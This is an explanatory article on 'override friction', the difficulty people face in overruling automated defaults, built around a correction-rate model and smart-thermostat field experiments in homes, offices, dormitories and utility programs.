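# Override friction: how hard it is to overrule an automated system, and how that can be measured

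## What override friction is

Override friction is how hard it is for a person to stop, change or reverse what an automated system does by default. Overriding a system can take attention, knowledge, effort, time, money or permission. Automated systems now write software, adjust the temperature of homes, enrol employees in savings plans and choose what people watch, and some of what they do goes against the wishes of the people it affects. Those people will often correct the behaviour if stepping in is easy, but if it is hard, the behaviour can continue for years even though nobody wants it. The term is new and has no standard definition or accepted benchmark, although researchers have long studied parts of the problem under other names.

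A smart thermostat illustrates all the parts of an override. Google's Rush Hour Rewards program lets energy companies reduce heating or cooling in homes with Nest thermostats when demand peaks, usually in return for a payment to the household. The energy company notifies Google, whose servers instruct the thermostat to change its target temperature, typically by up to 4°F for three to four hours, according to Google's *Nest Thermostat Temperature Adjustment Features*. Suppose a household keeps its air conditioning at 76°F and the program lets the house warm to 80°F. Someone gets too hot, walks to the thermostat and turns it back down.

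The program's adjustment is the *default*, which is what the system does if nobody intervenes. Turning the thermostat down is an *override*, a term Google also uses in its agreement with customers of the utility DTE Energy. Override friction is the whole burden of the override on that person, including the walk to the thermostat, the time spent working out why the house was hot, and any reward lost.

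### The parts of the cost

People can only override a change they have noticed. Rush Hour Rewards makes its changes fairly easy to notice. According to Google's *How Nest thermostats work with Rush Hour Rewards*, participants get a message the night before a morning event or at least an hour before an afternoon one, and a gold gear appears on the display. But rare "critical" events, used as a last resort against blackouts, come with little or no warning, according to *Learn about Rush Hour Rewards* from Renew Home, which runs the program with Google.

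Failing to notice an automated decision can cause more trouble than overriding it. In 2022 Denver7, a Colorado television station, interviewed a woman whose house had reached 80 degrees. She assumed that her air conditioner was broken and paid $99 for a service call, and the technician turned it on. She later suspected that her utility, Xcel Energy, was responsible, because she had joined its older energy-saving scheme a decade before, but this is her own guess. If she is right, she paid for the service call because she didn't realize that the utility was controlling her air conditioner.

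Then the person has to know that the behaviour can be changed, and how. Most people can guess that turning a thermostat changes the temperature. Fewer will guess that this ends only the current event, and that they have to use a different menu to leave the program. People need the same kind of knowledge to challenge decisions made with AI, and *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls for clear eligibility, notice of rights in plain language and "low-friction filing".

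People usually think of friction as effort, time and money. Leaving Rush Hour Rewards takes nine taps once the app is open, and the change can take up to 24 hours to go through. Turning the thermostat to stop an event takes only a second. But according to Google's *How do I enroll in Rush Hour Rewards or Seasonal Savings*, households that stop events repeatedly may lose some of their incentives, depending on the energy company's rules. Counting taps or seconds would miss that possible loss, as well as embarrassment and worry, which *Regulating Dark Patterns* (2023) lists as "emotional costs" alongside time and decision effort.

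The last kind of friction is needing permission. Nobody has to approve a change to the thermostat, but a doctor may have to give a reason for dismissing a drug warning, and an office worker may have to ask a facilities manager for a cooler room. Another Xcel customer told Denver7 that his thermostat had locked although he had never joined a program. He phoned the company, was told that no supervisor was available, and was still waiting for a call back more than a week later. Formal appeals have the same drawback on a larger scale, because they put the burden on the person the decision has already harmed. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) makes this point and warns organisations against treating an appeals process as an excuse for careless design.

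### Whether an override works, and for how long

A measure of override friction should record whether an override works as well as how hard it is to attempt, because a stop button that does nothing can still be easy to press. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to give a person influence, such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores the supervisor's interventions by default. People also need some sign that an override took effect. On a Nest thermostat, the leaf symbol disappears after a household opts out of an event, but the words "Rush Hour" stay on the screen until the event ends, so a person could wonder whether the override worked.

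*Persistence* is how long an override lasts before the system returns to its default. Turning the thermostat ends one event, but the household stays enrolled for the next. With the usual 6 to 12 events a season, someone who dislikes all of them can override each one, which takes a little trouble every time, or leave the program, which takes more trouble but only once.

In a *lockout*, the person affected cannot override the system at all. In 2022 Xcel locked 22,000 customers in the Denver area out of their thermostats for several hours while temperatures were in the 90s, according to Fox Business' *Colorado utility company locks 22,000 thermostats in 90 degree weather*. One customer said that he could normally override such a message, but that this time the thermostat stayed at "78 or 79".

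There are many degrees of difficulty between a free choice and a lockout. *Behavioural Sciences and the Regulation of Privacy on the Internet* (2025) discusses the legal scholar Ian Ayres's idea of "sticky defaults", which people can change only by accepting a burden that someone has chosen to impose. A policymaker can make a default more or less sticky by adding or removing steps. Marketers do this too, often making it harder to opt out of targeted advertising than to opt in.

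### A four-factor model

These pieces fit into a simple formula for the *correction rate*, the share of wrong defaults that people actually override with effect:

correction rate = P(notices) × P(knows how) × P(gain exceeds cost) × P(override works)

Each probability applies to the cases that got through the step before it. In a hypothetical example with probabilities of 0.6, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, people would notice 60 out of 100 wrong adjustments. They would know what to do in 48 of those cases, think it worth the trouble in 24, and succeed in overriding the system in about 22. The other 78 would stand, even though each step succeeds at least half the time.

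| Factor | Invented value | Correction rate if this factor alone rose to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Notices | 0.6 | 36% |
| Knows how | 0.8 | 27% |
| Gain exceeds cost | 0.5 | 43% |
| Override works | 0.9 | 24% |

Halving any one factor halves the correction rate, to about 11%, but some factors leave much more room for improvement than others. In this example, repairing every faulty control would raise the rate by about two percentage points, while making every override worth the effort would double it. A lockout reduces the last factor, and therefore the correction rate, to zero. Persistence mainly affects the third factor, because an override that lasts all summer provides far more comfort than one that lasts an afternoon.

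The formula is a proposal, but it resembles existing work. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person can supervise an AI system effectively only if they have causal power over the system, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power corresponds to whether the override works, and knowledge to whether the person notices that an override is needed and knows how to carry it out. The formula has no separate factor for self-control, so a supervisor whose mind wanders during a dull shift would be counted as failing to notice.

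The best evidence for separating attention from the other costs comes from American health insurance. *Inattention and Switching Costs as Sources of Inertia in Medicare Part D* (Heiss, McFadden and colleagues, 2019) studied prescription drug plans for 2007 to 2010. Enrollees could switch plans once a year, but few did, and those who did nothing ordinarily stayed in the same plan. A statistical model that assumes everybody compares plans every year can reproduce such low switching only with unreasonably large switching costs. Adding a separate stage for paying attention lowered the estimated costs. In the study's simulations, policies that raised attention worked at least as well as policies that reduced switching costs. Someone who measured override friction only by how rarely people override could likewise mistake inattention for a very large cost of acting.

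The factors may depend on one another. In the same work, Heiss and colleagues found that a shared trait, which they call acuity (the ability and willingness to choose diligently), affects both whether people pay attention and how burdensome switching seems to them. Splitting the invented population in half shows how this affects the formula. The diligent half notices 90% of wrong defaults and considers 80% of those worth overriding; for the other half the figures are 30% and 20%. The averages are still 0.6 and 0.5, but the correction rate is now 28%, because the people who notice are mostly the people who act. An alert that made everyone notice would raise the rate to 36%, a gain of 8 points rather than the 14 predicted by multiplying the averages.

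Knowledge can also depend on the power to act. In an experiment on human oversight involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one. How informed people felt may differ from what they knew, but the result suggests that removing an effective override could also weaken attention.

### Friction on accepting

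Some systems put the friction on accepting an action instead of on overruling it. An AI coding agent, a program that writes and runs software on a user's behalf, may show a *permission prompt*, a request for approval before it takes an action. By default the agent waits, and the action happens only if the user approves it.

Aviation researchers call it management by consent when the automation needs the operator's approval to act, and management by exception when it may start an action on its own. *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found a strong preference for management by consent, mostly because pilots wanted control. They leaned more toward management by exception when workload was high, time was short or tasks were less critical. Substantial numbers also said that overriding the automation was too easy, too difficult, or both, which suggests that the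 right amount of override friction may not be zero.

People leave wrong actions in place when overriding them is hard. If accepting an action also takes effort, useful actions stall and people get into the habit of saying yes, so wrong actions can go through with human approval. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes users who approve an agent's consequential actions from users who only observe it and have an emergency off switch. It lists "meaningless approvals" as an open problem for approvers.

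People can also technically comply with a requirement without making the effort it is meant to ensure. Tesla's Autosteer requires drivers to keep hold of the wheel for the car to continue steering itself. Chen and Schmidt (2024), in *Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction*, use this as an example of friction that is meant to help, and report that some drivers fooled the system by putting weights, or even oranges, on the steering wheel. Friction on accepting also involves more than time. In a randomized experiment on privacy policies, *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026) found that more structured reviews generally took longer, but that the burden people felt didn't rise uniformly with every form of friction.

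### Whose wishes count

Calculating a correction rate requires counting wrong defaults, and whether a default is wrong depends on whose standard is used. In the example of the house at 80°F, the resident, who is the user, wants it cooler. The energy company, which operates the program, wants the adjustment to hold so that it can avoid starting extra power plants. The designers at Google and Renew Home want a product that satisfies both. Neighbours on the same grid are third parties who benefit if the adjustment prevents a blackout. The resident may also disagree with their own decision in spring to sign up for the payment.

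People had this disagreement publicly in August 2026 over a video in which a Colorado woman described a thermostat message that she was not allowed to lower the temperature because the regional grid was under stress. The Daily Dot's *Colorado Woman's Smart Thermostat Warns Her Not to Lower AC* (2026) could not verify her account. According to the post that carried the video, she had enrolled in a voluntary Xcel program that pays new participants about $50 to $150. She wanted it to be easier for households with infants or elderly residents to opt out. One commenter replied that she had taken the money and now wanted back what she had signed away.

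Both sides have a point, because whether behaviour is misaligned depends on whose wishes are the standard. *Misaligned behaviour* is behaviour that departs from what a stated person or group wants or would endorse, so the choice of person or group changes the correction rate. Suppose residents dislike 40 of 100 adjustments and override 10 of those 40. Measured by the residents' wishes, the correction rate is 25%. If the energy company needed all 100 adjustments, then by its standard there was nothing to correct, and all ten overrides were *mistaken overrides*, meaning overrides of a default that was right.

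One way to set a standard is to hold decision makers to their own principles. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, do this for decisions such as loans. If a bank means to lend to people who will repay, then rejecting an applicant who would have repaid is "normatively incorrect", whatever the computer predicted. Because the bank can't know in advance who will repay, they add a weaker test: a decision is "epistemically correct" if it approves exactly those applicants whose true probability of repayment, given the facts about them, exceeds the bank's chosen threshold. An approval can therefore be epistemically correct even if the applicant later defaults. The approach gives applicants a strong argument in a dispute, because the bank already accepts the premise. It doesn't help someone who objects to the principle itself,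 and it would not settle whether the Colorado woman's comfort or the grid should take priority.

### Related terms

*Sludge* means needless administrative burden, whereas override friction also includes burdens that exist for a good reason. *Switching costs* are the burdens of leaving one product or plan for another, and economists have often estimated them by assuming that everyone had noticed the choice. *Contestability* concerns a person's ability to challenge a decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines it narrowly, as providing information that someone can use to demand that a decision be revoked. Override friction also includes the difficulty of making that demand and getting a result.

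## Smart thermostats at home: two field experiments

Changing the temperature on a smart thermostat is one of the easiest overrides, since people can do it from a phone. Two large field experiments recorded these overrides, and their results seem to conflict. In California, people overrode their thermostats more than once a day, and the promised energy savings never appeared. In Ontario, overriding was about as easy, but people seldom did it and kept most of the savings.

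### New thermostats and no savings

Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022), in *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, studied 1,385 Californian households that had volunteered at places like malls, markets and festivals. The researchers offered a random half a free Honeywell smart thermostat with professional installation. The others kept their existing thermostats. Of the households offered one, 73% got it, 19% declined, and technical problems ruled out the rest.

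The smart thermostat let people schedule temperatures for every day of the week and change them at any time on the wall unit, a website or a phone. This made an energy-saving plan easier to set up and easier to abandon.

Over 18 months of meter readings, the thermostats had no significant effect on energy use. The estimates are a 0.09% fall in electricity use and a 1.70% rise in gas use. Engineering manuals that energy companies use to justify their efficiency programs had predicted savings of 1.3% for electricity and 4.0% for gas. The gas estimate is precise enough to rule out the predicted saving. Brandon and colleagues report that they can also reject the electricity prediction with their most detailed model, but this is less convincing because their standard error is about 2% of average use, larger than the predicted saving.

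The researchers looked for an explanation in a log of almost four million heating and cooling events from 372 households. The log ran from July 2012 to January 2013 and came mostly from the first of their two experiments, in Northern California. It had no labels for overrides, so the researchers inferred them from the timing of each change. Because scheduled changes cluster in the first three seconds of a minute, they counted a change at any other second as a temporary override.

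Almost every household programmed a schedule, usually on the day of installation, and typical settings were in line with US Department of Energy recommendations. Schedules averaged about 3.7 settings a day. But people also made about 1.7 temporary overrides a day, and these generally used more energy than the schedule would have. Scheduled heating temperatures averaged about 64°F, while heating overrides averaged more than 67°F. Scheduled cooling temperatures averaged about 79°F, and cooling overrides about 77.5°F.

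Some of these overrides were planned. A few households set their heating to about 55°F in the morning, which practically turned it off, and turned it up by hand when they got home. This is sensible if you don't know when you'll be back, but a count of overrides makes it look as if these households rejected their schedules every day.

Brandon and colleagues then checked whether people who used the device as engineers had assumed saved energy. In Northern California, households that programmed more settings than the median used 8% less gas than the control group, and the top tenth used 19% less. They showed no such savings on electricity. The tenth of households that overrode most often used about 32% more gas.

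These figures fit the idea that overrides undid the savings, but they compare groups defined by what people did after the experiment started, and the researchers warn against reading them as causal. The researchers also found, by the same method, that 179 households with no usable log used about 12% more gas than the control group, even though 143 of them never had the thermostat installed. Differences of this size can therefore arise just from which households end up in each group.

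The main argument also has a gap, because nobody logged the old thermostats in the control group, and those households may have turned the dial just as often. The experiment measured the combined effect of schedules, remote control and messages comparing people's settings with those of similar households, so it can't isolate the effect of easier overrides.

### An automatic change that people mostly left alone

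Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*, studied people who already owned smart thermostats. In 2019 the manufacturer Ecobee released Eco+, software with a feature that raises the temperature setting when electricity is expensive. In Ontario, electricity cost double the off-peak price from 11 a.m. to 5 p.m. on summer weekdays, according to Resources for the Future's *Savings versus Comfort*. If a household had scheduled 72°F for the afternoon, the feature could raise the setting to 73–76°F. It could also cool the house beforehand, while electricity was cheaper.

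Households had to agree to Eco+ before it would run, so the researchers used an encouragement design, randomizing the invitation instead of the feature. On August 6, 2019, Ecobee sent emails and app notifications to one group and nothing to the other. The main analysis covers 2,133 thermostats with motion sensor data, 1,319 of them in the invited group.

Simply comparing people who turned the feature on with people who didn't would be misleading, because the two groups might have behaved differently anyway. An encouragement design compares everyone who got the invitation with everyone who didn't, and then adjusts for how many people it persuaded. Across the whole invited group, the afternoon setting rose by an average of 0.40°F. The invitation had raised the share of homes using the feature by about 24 percentage points, so the effect in those homes was roughly

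0.40°F ÷ 0.24 ≈ 1.7°F

The full statistical model gives 1.68°F, assuming that the invitation changed settings only through the time-of-use feature. That assumption could be somewhat wrong, because Eco+ had four other components and 701 invited households enrolled in Eco+ without ever activating the time-of-use feature. But the setting rose significantly only in the expensive hours, when this feature should act, which gives the assumption some support.

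Enrolment was partial mainly because households had to answer two questions. About 80% of invited households signed up for Eco+, but only 62% of those named their electricity company, and only 61% of that group said they paid time-of-use prices. The feature needed both answers, and it ran in only 367 of the 1,319 invited homes. More than 90% of Ontario households were on time-of-use prices, so many of the people who dropped out probably qualified. Blonz and colleagues think they didn't know the answers and either skipped the questions or gave up. This friction in accepting a change stopped about two-thirds of the people who had signed up.

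In the homes where it ran, the feature cut air conditioning by 7.3 minutes per peak hour, or 88%. It saved households an estimated C$0.22 to C$0.29 a day. The researchers measured discomfort as the gap between the actual temperature and the one each household had scheduled in July, counting only hours when sensors detected someone at home. The average gap grew by about 0.2°F in peak hours. Almost all the discomfort was among the third of households usually home during the day, whose homes were about half a degree further from their preferred temperature.

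### Leave, change the setting, or turn it down

People who disliked the warmer afternoons could respond in three main ways. The one that took the most effort was leaving for somewhere cooler. Motion sensors showed no significant change in movement at home at any hour, and even the largest estimated change was about two minutes an hour. This isn't surprising, because few people would go out because their home was half a degree warmer. The sensors would also miss one person leaving while the rest of the family stayed.

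Changing the feature's strength took less effort. A slider ran from 1, which effectively turned the feature off, to 5, the most aggressive setting, with 4 as the default. Among 1,151 households, 72% had the same setting in late January 2020 as when they signed up. Of the 318 that had changed it, 55% had lowered it and 45% had raised it. Only 76 households lowered it to 1 after signing up, while another 100 had chosen 1 during setup.

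Some of the other households may have had nothing to react to, so they weren't necessarily satisfied. Blonz and colleagues describe these as Eco+ households, and most enrolled households in their main sample never activated the time-of-use feature. The warm weather also ended less than two months after the invitation. The researchers expect savings to continue in later summers because so few people turned the feature off, but they didn't observe a second summer.

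The easiest response was a temporary override, which usually meant turning the thermostat down a degree or two. In peak hours without an override, the feature raised the setting by 1.71°F. With an override in effect, the estimated change was −0.40°F, which isn't distinguishable from zero. These estimates suggest that overrides canceled the whole adjustment, but the second has a standard error of about 1°F, so some of the adjustment could have remained.

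Overrides were also rare. People made one during peak hours on about 5% of summer days. The rate was just over 6% when it was above 80°F outside and 2.8% when it stayed below 70°F. But the 5% figure matches a table covering the period before the invitation, and the temperature breakdown, from the 2024 online appendix by Blonz and colleagues, uses data from summer 2018. These rates therefore mostly describe how often people overrode their own schedules before the new feature existed.

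There is better evidence that people rarely overrode the feature itself. Its average effect on the setting was 1.68°F with overrides included and 1.71°F without them. The gap would have been much bigger if people had overridden the feature for a large part of the afternoon.

### Why overrides mattered more in California

Blonz and colleagues point out that Ontario households paid time-varying prices and had newer, automated thermostats. Either could explain the different results, but so could several other things.

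| | California | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity price | Over 90% of households on tiered prices that didn't vary by time of day | Peak price double the off-peak price |
| Thermostat | Newly installed in 2012–13 | Owned for at least a year by 2019 |
| Comparison group | Kept its old thermostats | Had smart thermostats too |
| What people overrode | Their own schedules | Their own schedules or an automatic change |
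| Overrides counted | All hours, heating and cooling | Peak hours on summer weekdays |
| Participants | Volunteers for a free device | Existing owners who shared their data |

The gap between California's 1.7 overrides a day and Ontario's overrides on 5% of days comes partly from how the two experiments defined an override. In California, a household that turned up the heating at breakfast and again at dinner was counted as making two overrides. Neither would have counted in Ontario, where the researchers looked only at cooling between 11 a.m. and 5 p.m. They also left out any override already in effect at 10 a.m. Nobody has recalculated the two rates on the same basis.

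I think the comparison groups matter even more.

The California experiment tested a package that made overriding easier for only one group, so any extra overriding could reduce the measured savings. In the Ontario experiment, both groups could already override from their phones, so any energy lost to easy overrides was lost in both groups and drops out of the comparison. The Ontario result shows that automation can save energy in homes where overriding is already easy, but it doesn't show whether making overrides easier wastes energy.

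Neither experiment varied prices, so neither can test their effect on overriding. In Ontario, even a household that canceled the feature for a whole day would give up less than 30 Canadian cents on average, which probably didn't stop many people who were hot. Prices could still matter in other ways, for example by making people feel that the feature's adjustments were justified.

The size of the temperature change is a more promising explanation. An average rise of 1.7°F is modest, and a house takes about three hours to warm up enough to cause discomfort. In California, the average heating override was about 3.5°F above the average scheduled temperature, which suggests that some schedules were far from what people wanted once they were home. *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How?* (Méndez, Meier and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which the size of an imposed change was a key predictor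 of when people overrode it. It also reports that overrides cancel nearly half of the potential reductions when utilities control thermostats directly, so overrides can undo more of the effect of automation than they did in Ontario.

The Ontario data offer some support for this. Discomfort and movement both rose quickly in the minutes before an override, perhaps because some people were coming home to a warm house and turning the thermostat down. But households chose their own slider settings, so comparing strong settings with weak ones would mix the effect of the temperature change with differences between the households that chose them. Assigning the size of the change at random would avoid this problem.

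Another likely reason is that some homes were empty, with no one there to override the thermostat. The feature raised the setting by 2.3°F in homes where people were rarely in during peak hours and by 1.5°F where they were often in, as you'd expect if people at home overrode it more. However, the estimates are imprecise, and the middle group had the smallest rise, at 1.2°F.

The households in both experiments also selected themselves. Those in Ontario had bought a smart thermostat, agreed to share their data, accepted an invitation and answered two questions about their electricity, so people who hate giving up control of their thermostat had several chances to drop out. The Californians only had to accept a free device. Users TCP's *Improving uptake of smart thermostats (CA)* (2024) describes a trial in which messages about financial rewards drew more people into a thermostat program than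 messages about the environment or ease of use. People who join for the money may be more willing to tolerate a warm afternoon. Random assignment makes the comparison within each experiment fair, but it doesn't make the Californians comparable with the Ontarians.

### A correction for the household, a loss for the grid

When someone in Ontario comes home to a warm house at 4 p.m. and turns the thermostat down, the household sees a correction, but an energy planner sees a mistaken override.

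The two standards conflict most between 4 and 5 p.m. That hour had more overrides than any other peak hour, about 20% of the total. Blonz and colleagues also use this hour to show what the feature could do for the grid. They estimate that if Ontario gave away 100,000 smart thermostats and 24% of households activated the feature, demand in that hour would fall by 8 to 11 megawatts, about a quarter of the capacity of a small power plant built for peak demand.

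Something similar may have happened in California. On 18 days when the utility asked customers to conserve, homes with the new thermostats used 4.0% less electricity. The hourly estimates are noisy, but they suggest that these households saved energy before the peak period began and lost some of those savings before it ended.

Brandon and colleagues judge the thermostats mainly by energy use and conclude that the subsidy money would do more good elsewhere. That conclusion is reasonable for energy policy, but energy use doesn't measure the comfort a family gained when it scheduled 64°F, felt cold and turned the heating up to 67°F. The default was the family's own schedule, so the override replaced what someone had wanted when programming the thermostat with what someone wanted that evening. These may have been different people, since the log doesn't show who in the household made each change.

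Neither study reports a correction rate, because counting overrides doesn't show how many wrong defaults people left in place. The Ontario data could be used to estimate one roughly, by counting the hours when people were home and the temperature was, say, 2°F above what they preferred, and then working out how often they overrode it. This estimate would assume that people wanted the same temperatures in August and September as they had scheduled in July.

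### Temporary overrides and lasting settings

A temporary override on an Ecobee thermostat normally lasts until the next scheduled temperature. Moving the slider changes what the feature does every day from then on, but people have to know that the slider exists, find it, and guess which number will suit them.

Changing the slider may not be worth the trouble for many households. Suppose an override takes 5 seconds and changing the slider takes 2 minutes, including the time to find it. Changing the slider then saves time only if it prevents more than 24 overrides. Ontario had 93 weekdays hot enough for the feature to run in summer 2019, so a household that overrode on 5% of them would do so about five times. Even if it disliked the default on all five days, it would spend less time overriding than changing the slider. These times are invented, but in general, a quick temporary override makes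 people less likely to change the underlying setting.

Designers can also make one kind of override easier to make permanent than another. When someone in the California experiment made a temporary change that saved energy, the thermostat asked whether to make it permanent. Brandon and colleagues describe no such offer for changes that used more energy. A person who kept turning the heating up would have had to edit the schedule.

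Blonz and colleagues argue that people would never override their thermostats if doing so were prohibitively difficult. Since people sometimes do, the researchers conclude that their results don't just reflect a bias towards the default. This is a good argument about temporary overrides. Of the 2,133 households, 1,649 overrode their thermostats at some point, so most clearly knew how and sometimes thought it was worth it. The argument is weaker as evidence that people were content the rest of the time, because they may not have noticed the change, or may have been slightly too warm and not bothered to act.

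The argument also doesn't apply to the slider, which people may not have known about or remembered. Some of the evidence suggests that people were happy with their settings. Those who moved the slider raised it almost as often as they lowered it, and Resources for the Future reports that people who were always home during peak hours were no more likely than others to disable the feature. But more households chose the lowest setting during setup, when the slider was in front of them, than switched to it over the following months. This could mean that people stopped thinking about the slider after setup, or just that those who objected most chose the lowest setting immediately.

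Méndez and colleagues analyzed data from 1,263 Californian thermostats from 2017 to 2025 and found that 63.4% of households kept the factory schedules and barely varied their temperatures. Their settings showed no detectable change even in response to the pandemic in 2020. The researchers list several possible reasons, including confusing menus and satisfaction with the settings, but say their data can't distinguish between them.

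Ecobee could test whether people choose the setting they want by randomly starting some households at 3 on the slider and others at 5, as economists have done with default contributions to retirement plans. If both groups drifted towards the same setting, that would suggest people were choosing what they wanted. If each group stayed where it started, many households in at least one group would have a setting they wouldn't have picked.

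## Thermostats set by employers, universities and utilities

In the Californian and Ontario homes, people overrode schedules they had written or a feature they had agreed to. In offices, dormitories and some utility programs, an employer, university or energy company sets the temperature. These organisations can also assign different defaults at random, which makes it easier to find out what leads people to override them.

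### Small changes and large ones

For *Testing the effect of defaults on the thermostat settings of OECD employees* (2013), Brown, Johnstone and colleagues changed the default thermostat setting in an OECD office building during the winter heating season and recorded the settings employees chose over six weeks. When the default fell by 1°C (1.8°F), the chosen setting fell by 0.38°C on average, so employees undid more than half of the change. Brown and colleagues attribute 65% of the 0.38°C to the occupants' behaviour, although the p-value of 0.044 is only just below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

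Cutting the default thermostat setting by 1°C lowered the settings people chose by more than cutting it by 2°C did. This can happen when the larger cut leads many more people to override the default. If everyone who overrides it returns to the old setting, the average fall is the size of the cut multiplied by the share of people who keep it. Doubling the cut then reduces the average fall if it more than halves that share. In an invented example, 60% of people keep a 1°C cut and 25% keep a 2°C cut, so the average setting falls by 0.6°C with the smaller cut and 0.5°C with the larger one.

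This suggests that people leave a change alone until it passes some threshold, because they don't notice it or don't think it's worth getting up for. Once a larger change has sent them to the thermostat, they have no reason to undo only part of it. Nelson-Poteet (2025), in *Nudgeable, to a Degree*, a master's thesis at the University of Delaware, reports that Brown and colleagues offered a similar explanation, in which people feel no difference within some range of temperatures and gradual changes may widen that range. Nelson-Poteet also describes a "boomerang effect" in the OECD experiment, in which the more extreme defaults led to enough overrides to wipe out the savings.

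Small cuts therefore suit an employer trying to save energy. But a threshold also means that a slightly wrong default can last for years where people would correct a very wrong one within the hour.

Employees who had adjusted their thermostats more often before the experiment were less affected by the new default. They may have cared more about the temperature, or they may have found overriding easier because they already knew how the thermostat worked. *Nudges That Fail* (Sunstein, 2016) supports the first explanation, giving strong existing preferences as one of two main reasons defaults don't work. The first explanation would mean that the other employees didn't mind the cold much, and the second would mean that some did mind but faced more friction. The OECD experiment can't separate the two, but Nelson-Poteet surveyed people as well as recording their thermostats.

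### Thermostats that residents thought were broken

Nelson-Poteet's experiment covered 566 rooms in five University of Delaware residence halls, most of them shared by two students. The system heated a room that fell below 72°F and cooled one that rose above 75°F, and residents could shift both limits up or down by as much as 3°F. For four weeks in autumn 2024, facilities staff reset the thermostats remotely at about 6 a.m. without telling the residents. They moved some rooms straight to the lowest setting, −3°F. Others started at 0 and went down by a degree a week. A control group started at 0, which staff did not change after that.

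Staff reset some rooms every weekday and others only on Tuesdays and Thursdays, which changed how long an override lasted. A student who turned up the heat on a Thursday evening kept it until Friday morning with weekday resets, but until Tuesday with twice-weekly resets. Among rooms that went straight to −3°F, those reset every weekday had 3.8 manual adjustments each over the four weeks, compared with 2.3 for those reset twice a week. The two groups had about the same average settings. The extra overrides probably came from residents redoing adjustments that staff had reset, so the higher count didn't mean that more people objected.

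The first week also worked much like the test suggested for Ecobee's slider, because staff started different rooms at different settings. On the twice-weekly schedule, 46% of the rooms that staff set to 0 stayed there all week, as did 84% of those set to −3°F. If the two groups were alike, at least 30% of rooms would have stayed at whichever of the two settings staff chose (46% + 84% − 100%). Room temperatures in the two groups ended up about 1.4°F apart, at averages of 73.0°F and 71.7°F. Some residents may not have felt the difference, but they can't all have been getting the temperature they liked best.

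More rooms stayed at −3°F partly because students liked cool rooms. The control group drifted to an average of −1.7°F without any encouragement. This preference may also explain why lowering the temperature gradually had no advantage in Delaware, where the final default was only about a degree below what residents chose themselves. Somasundaram, Koch and Lim (2023), in *Raising the AC temperature in the tropics, one degree at a time*, found that raising air-conditioning temperatures gradually did work better, both during the intervention and afterward.

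After the experiment, 235 residents completed a survey, about a fifth of those invited. Of these, 24% hadn't known how to adjust the thermostat in their own room. About 45% weren't sure whether the thermostat worked properly, and 27% thought it didn't. Staff inspected every room and found no evidence of a broken thermostat. One student in an earlier pilot had tried the thermostat once, decided it didn't work, and never touched it again.

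Students could easily have thought their thermostats didn't work. Most rooms stopped cooling at around 71°F even when the setting allowed 69°F, and staff were undoing residents' changes overnight. In the rooms staff had been resetting, 30% of respondents thought the thermostat was faulty, compared with 21% in the control group. With so few responses, that difference could be due to chance.

About 64% of the rooms that went straight to −3°F stayed there for all four weeks. That figure combines students who liked the temperature, students who didn't know how to change it or thought the thermostat was broken, and any who wanted a colder room, since −3°F was as low as the thermostat went. It therefore doesn't measure how many residents approved of the setting. Nelson-Poteet warns that teaching residents to use their thermostats could backfire as an energy policy, because some of them stayed at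 the default out of ignorance. If a policy works better when people don't know they can refuse it, a low refusal rate is poor evidence that they agree with it.

Ignorance was only part of the explanation, since three-quarters of respondents knew how to adjust their thermostats. Of the 235 respondents, 156 said that other people's comfort affected whether they did, as you'd expect in a shared room. In the working paper on the OECD experiment, by contrast, the pattern was no different between shared and single offices. In the survey, 83% said they would adjust the temperature more often if it were easier, for example with a phone app. The survey itself must have reminded people that they had a thermostat, yet only 43 of the 156 rooms Nelson-Poteet could track had a manual adjustment afterwards.

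After learning about the experiment, 34% of respondents felt positive about it, 47% neutral and 19% negative. But 31% said they wouldn't take $25 to go through it again for a semester. By comparison, Nelson-Poteet estimated that a follow-up scheme with different settings would save the university about $475 a semester across all 566 rooms, or less than a dollar a room. Although the question was hypothetical and some students may have been holding out for more money, the answers suggest that a sizeable minority disliked a default that few people bothered to override.

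Residents did react when they were more uncomfortable. An earlier pilot in warm weather lasted only a week because so many students complained to the facilities department about room temperatures.

### One app with two defaults

The Delaware students said that an app would make them adjust their thermostats more. *Take the Load Off* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of an app in an experiment with a large Canadian electricity company. From February 2022 to June 2023, the company asked households to use less electricity during three-hour "peak events", usually about three a month. Households got notifications 21 hours and 2 hours before each event.

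The researchers invited eligible households at random to one of three programs. In the manual program, people had to turn devices down themselves. In the app program, electricians installed controllers on water heaters, car chargers or the thermostats of electric heaters that let people turn them down from their phones. Households in the automated program got the same equipment, but the company turned the devices down for them unless they opted out.

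Each household had its own random schedule of events, so the researchers could compare a home in an event with a similar nearby home that wasn't in one, at the same time and in the same weather. They could also compare each household with itself on other days, which matters because people had chosen whether to accept the invitation.

| | Automated | App | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 177 | 184 | 242 |
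| If the household did nothing | Company turned devices down | No change | No change |
| Average cut in electricity use | 26.3% | 4.8% | 5.3% |
| Cut on event days when nobody opened the app | 21.8% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Cut on event days when somebody did | 24.6% | 5.9% | 5.6% |

The automated program cut electricity use about five times as much as either of the other programs. Being able to turn devices down from a phone made no significant difference on average. Even on days when people in the app program opened the app, they saved only about 6%.

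One reason may be that the app reduced the physical effort of turning off a water heater, when the bigger obstacle was remembering to do it. Turning the heater off took two taps instead of a trip to the basement, but people couldn't schedule this in advance. They had to do it shortly before or during the event, at 5 p.m. on a weekday, and then remember to turn the heater back on unless they had scheduled that. The households in the app program that saved the most opened the app on 54% of days, compared with 32% for the top savers in the automated program.

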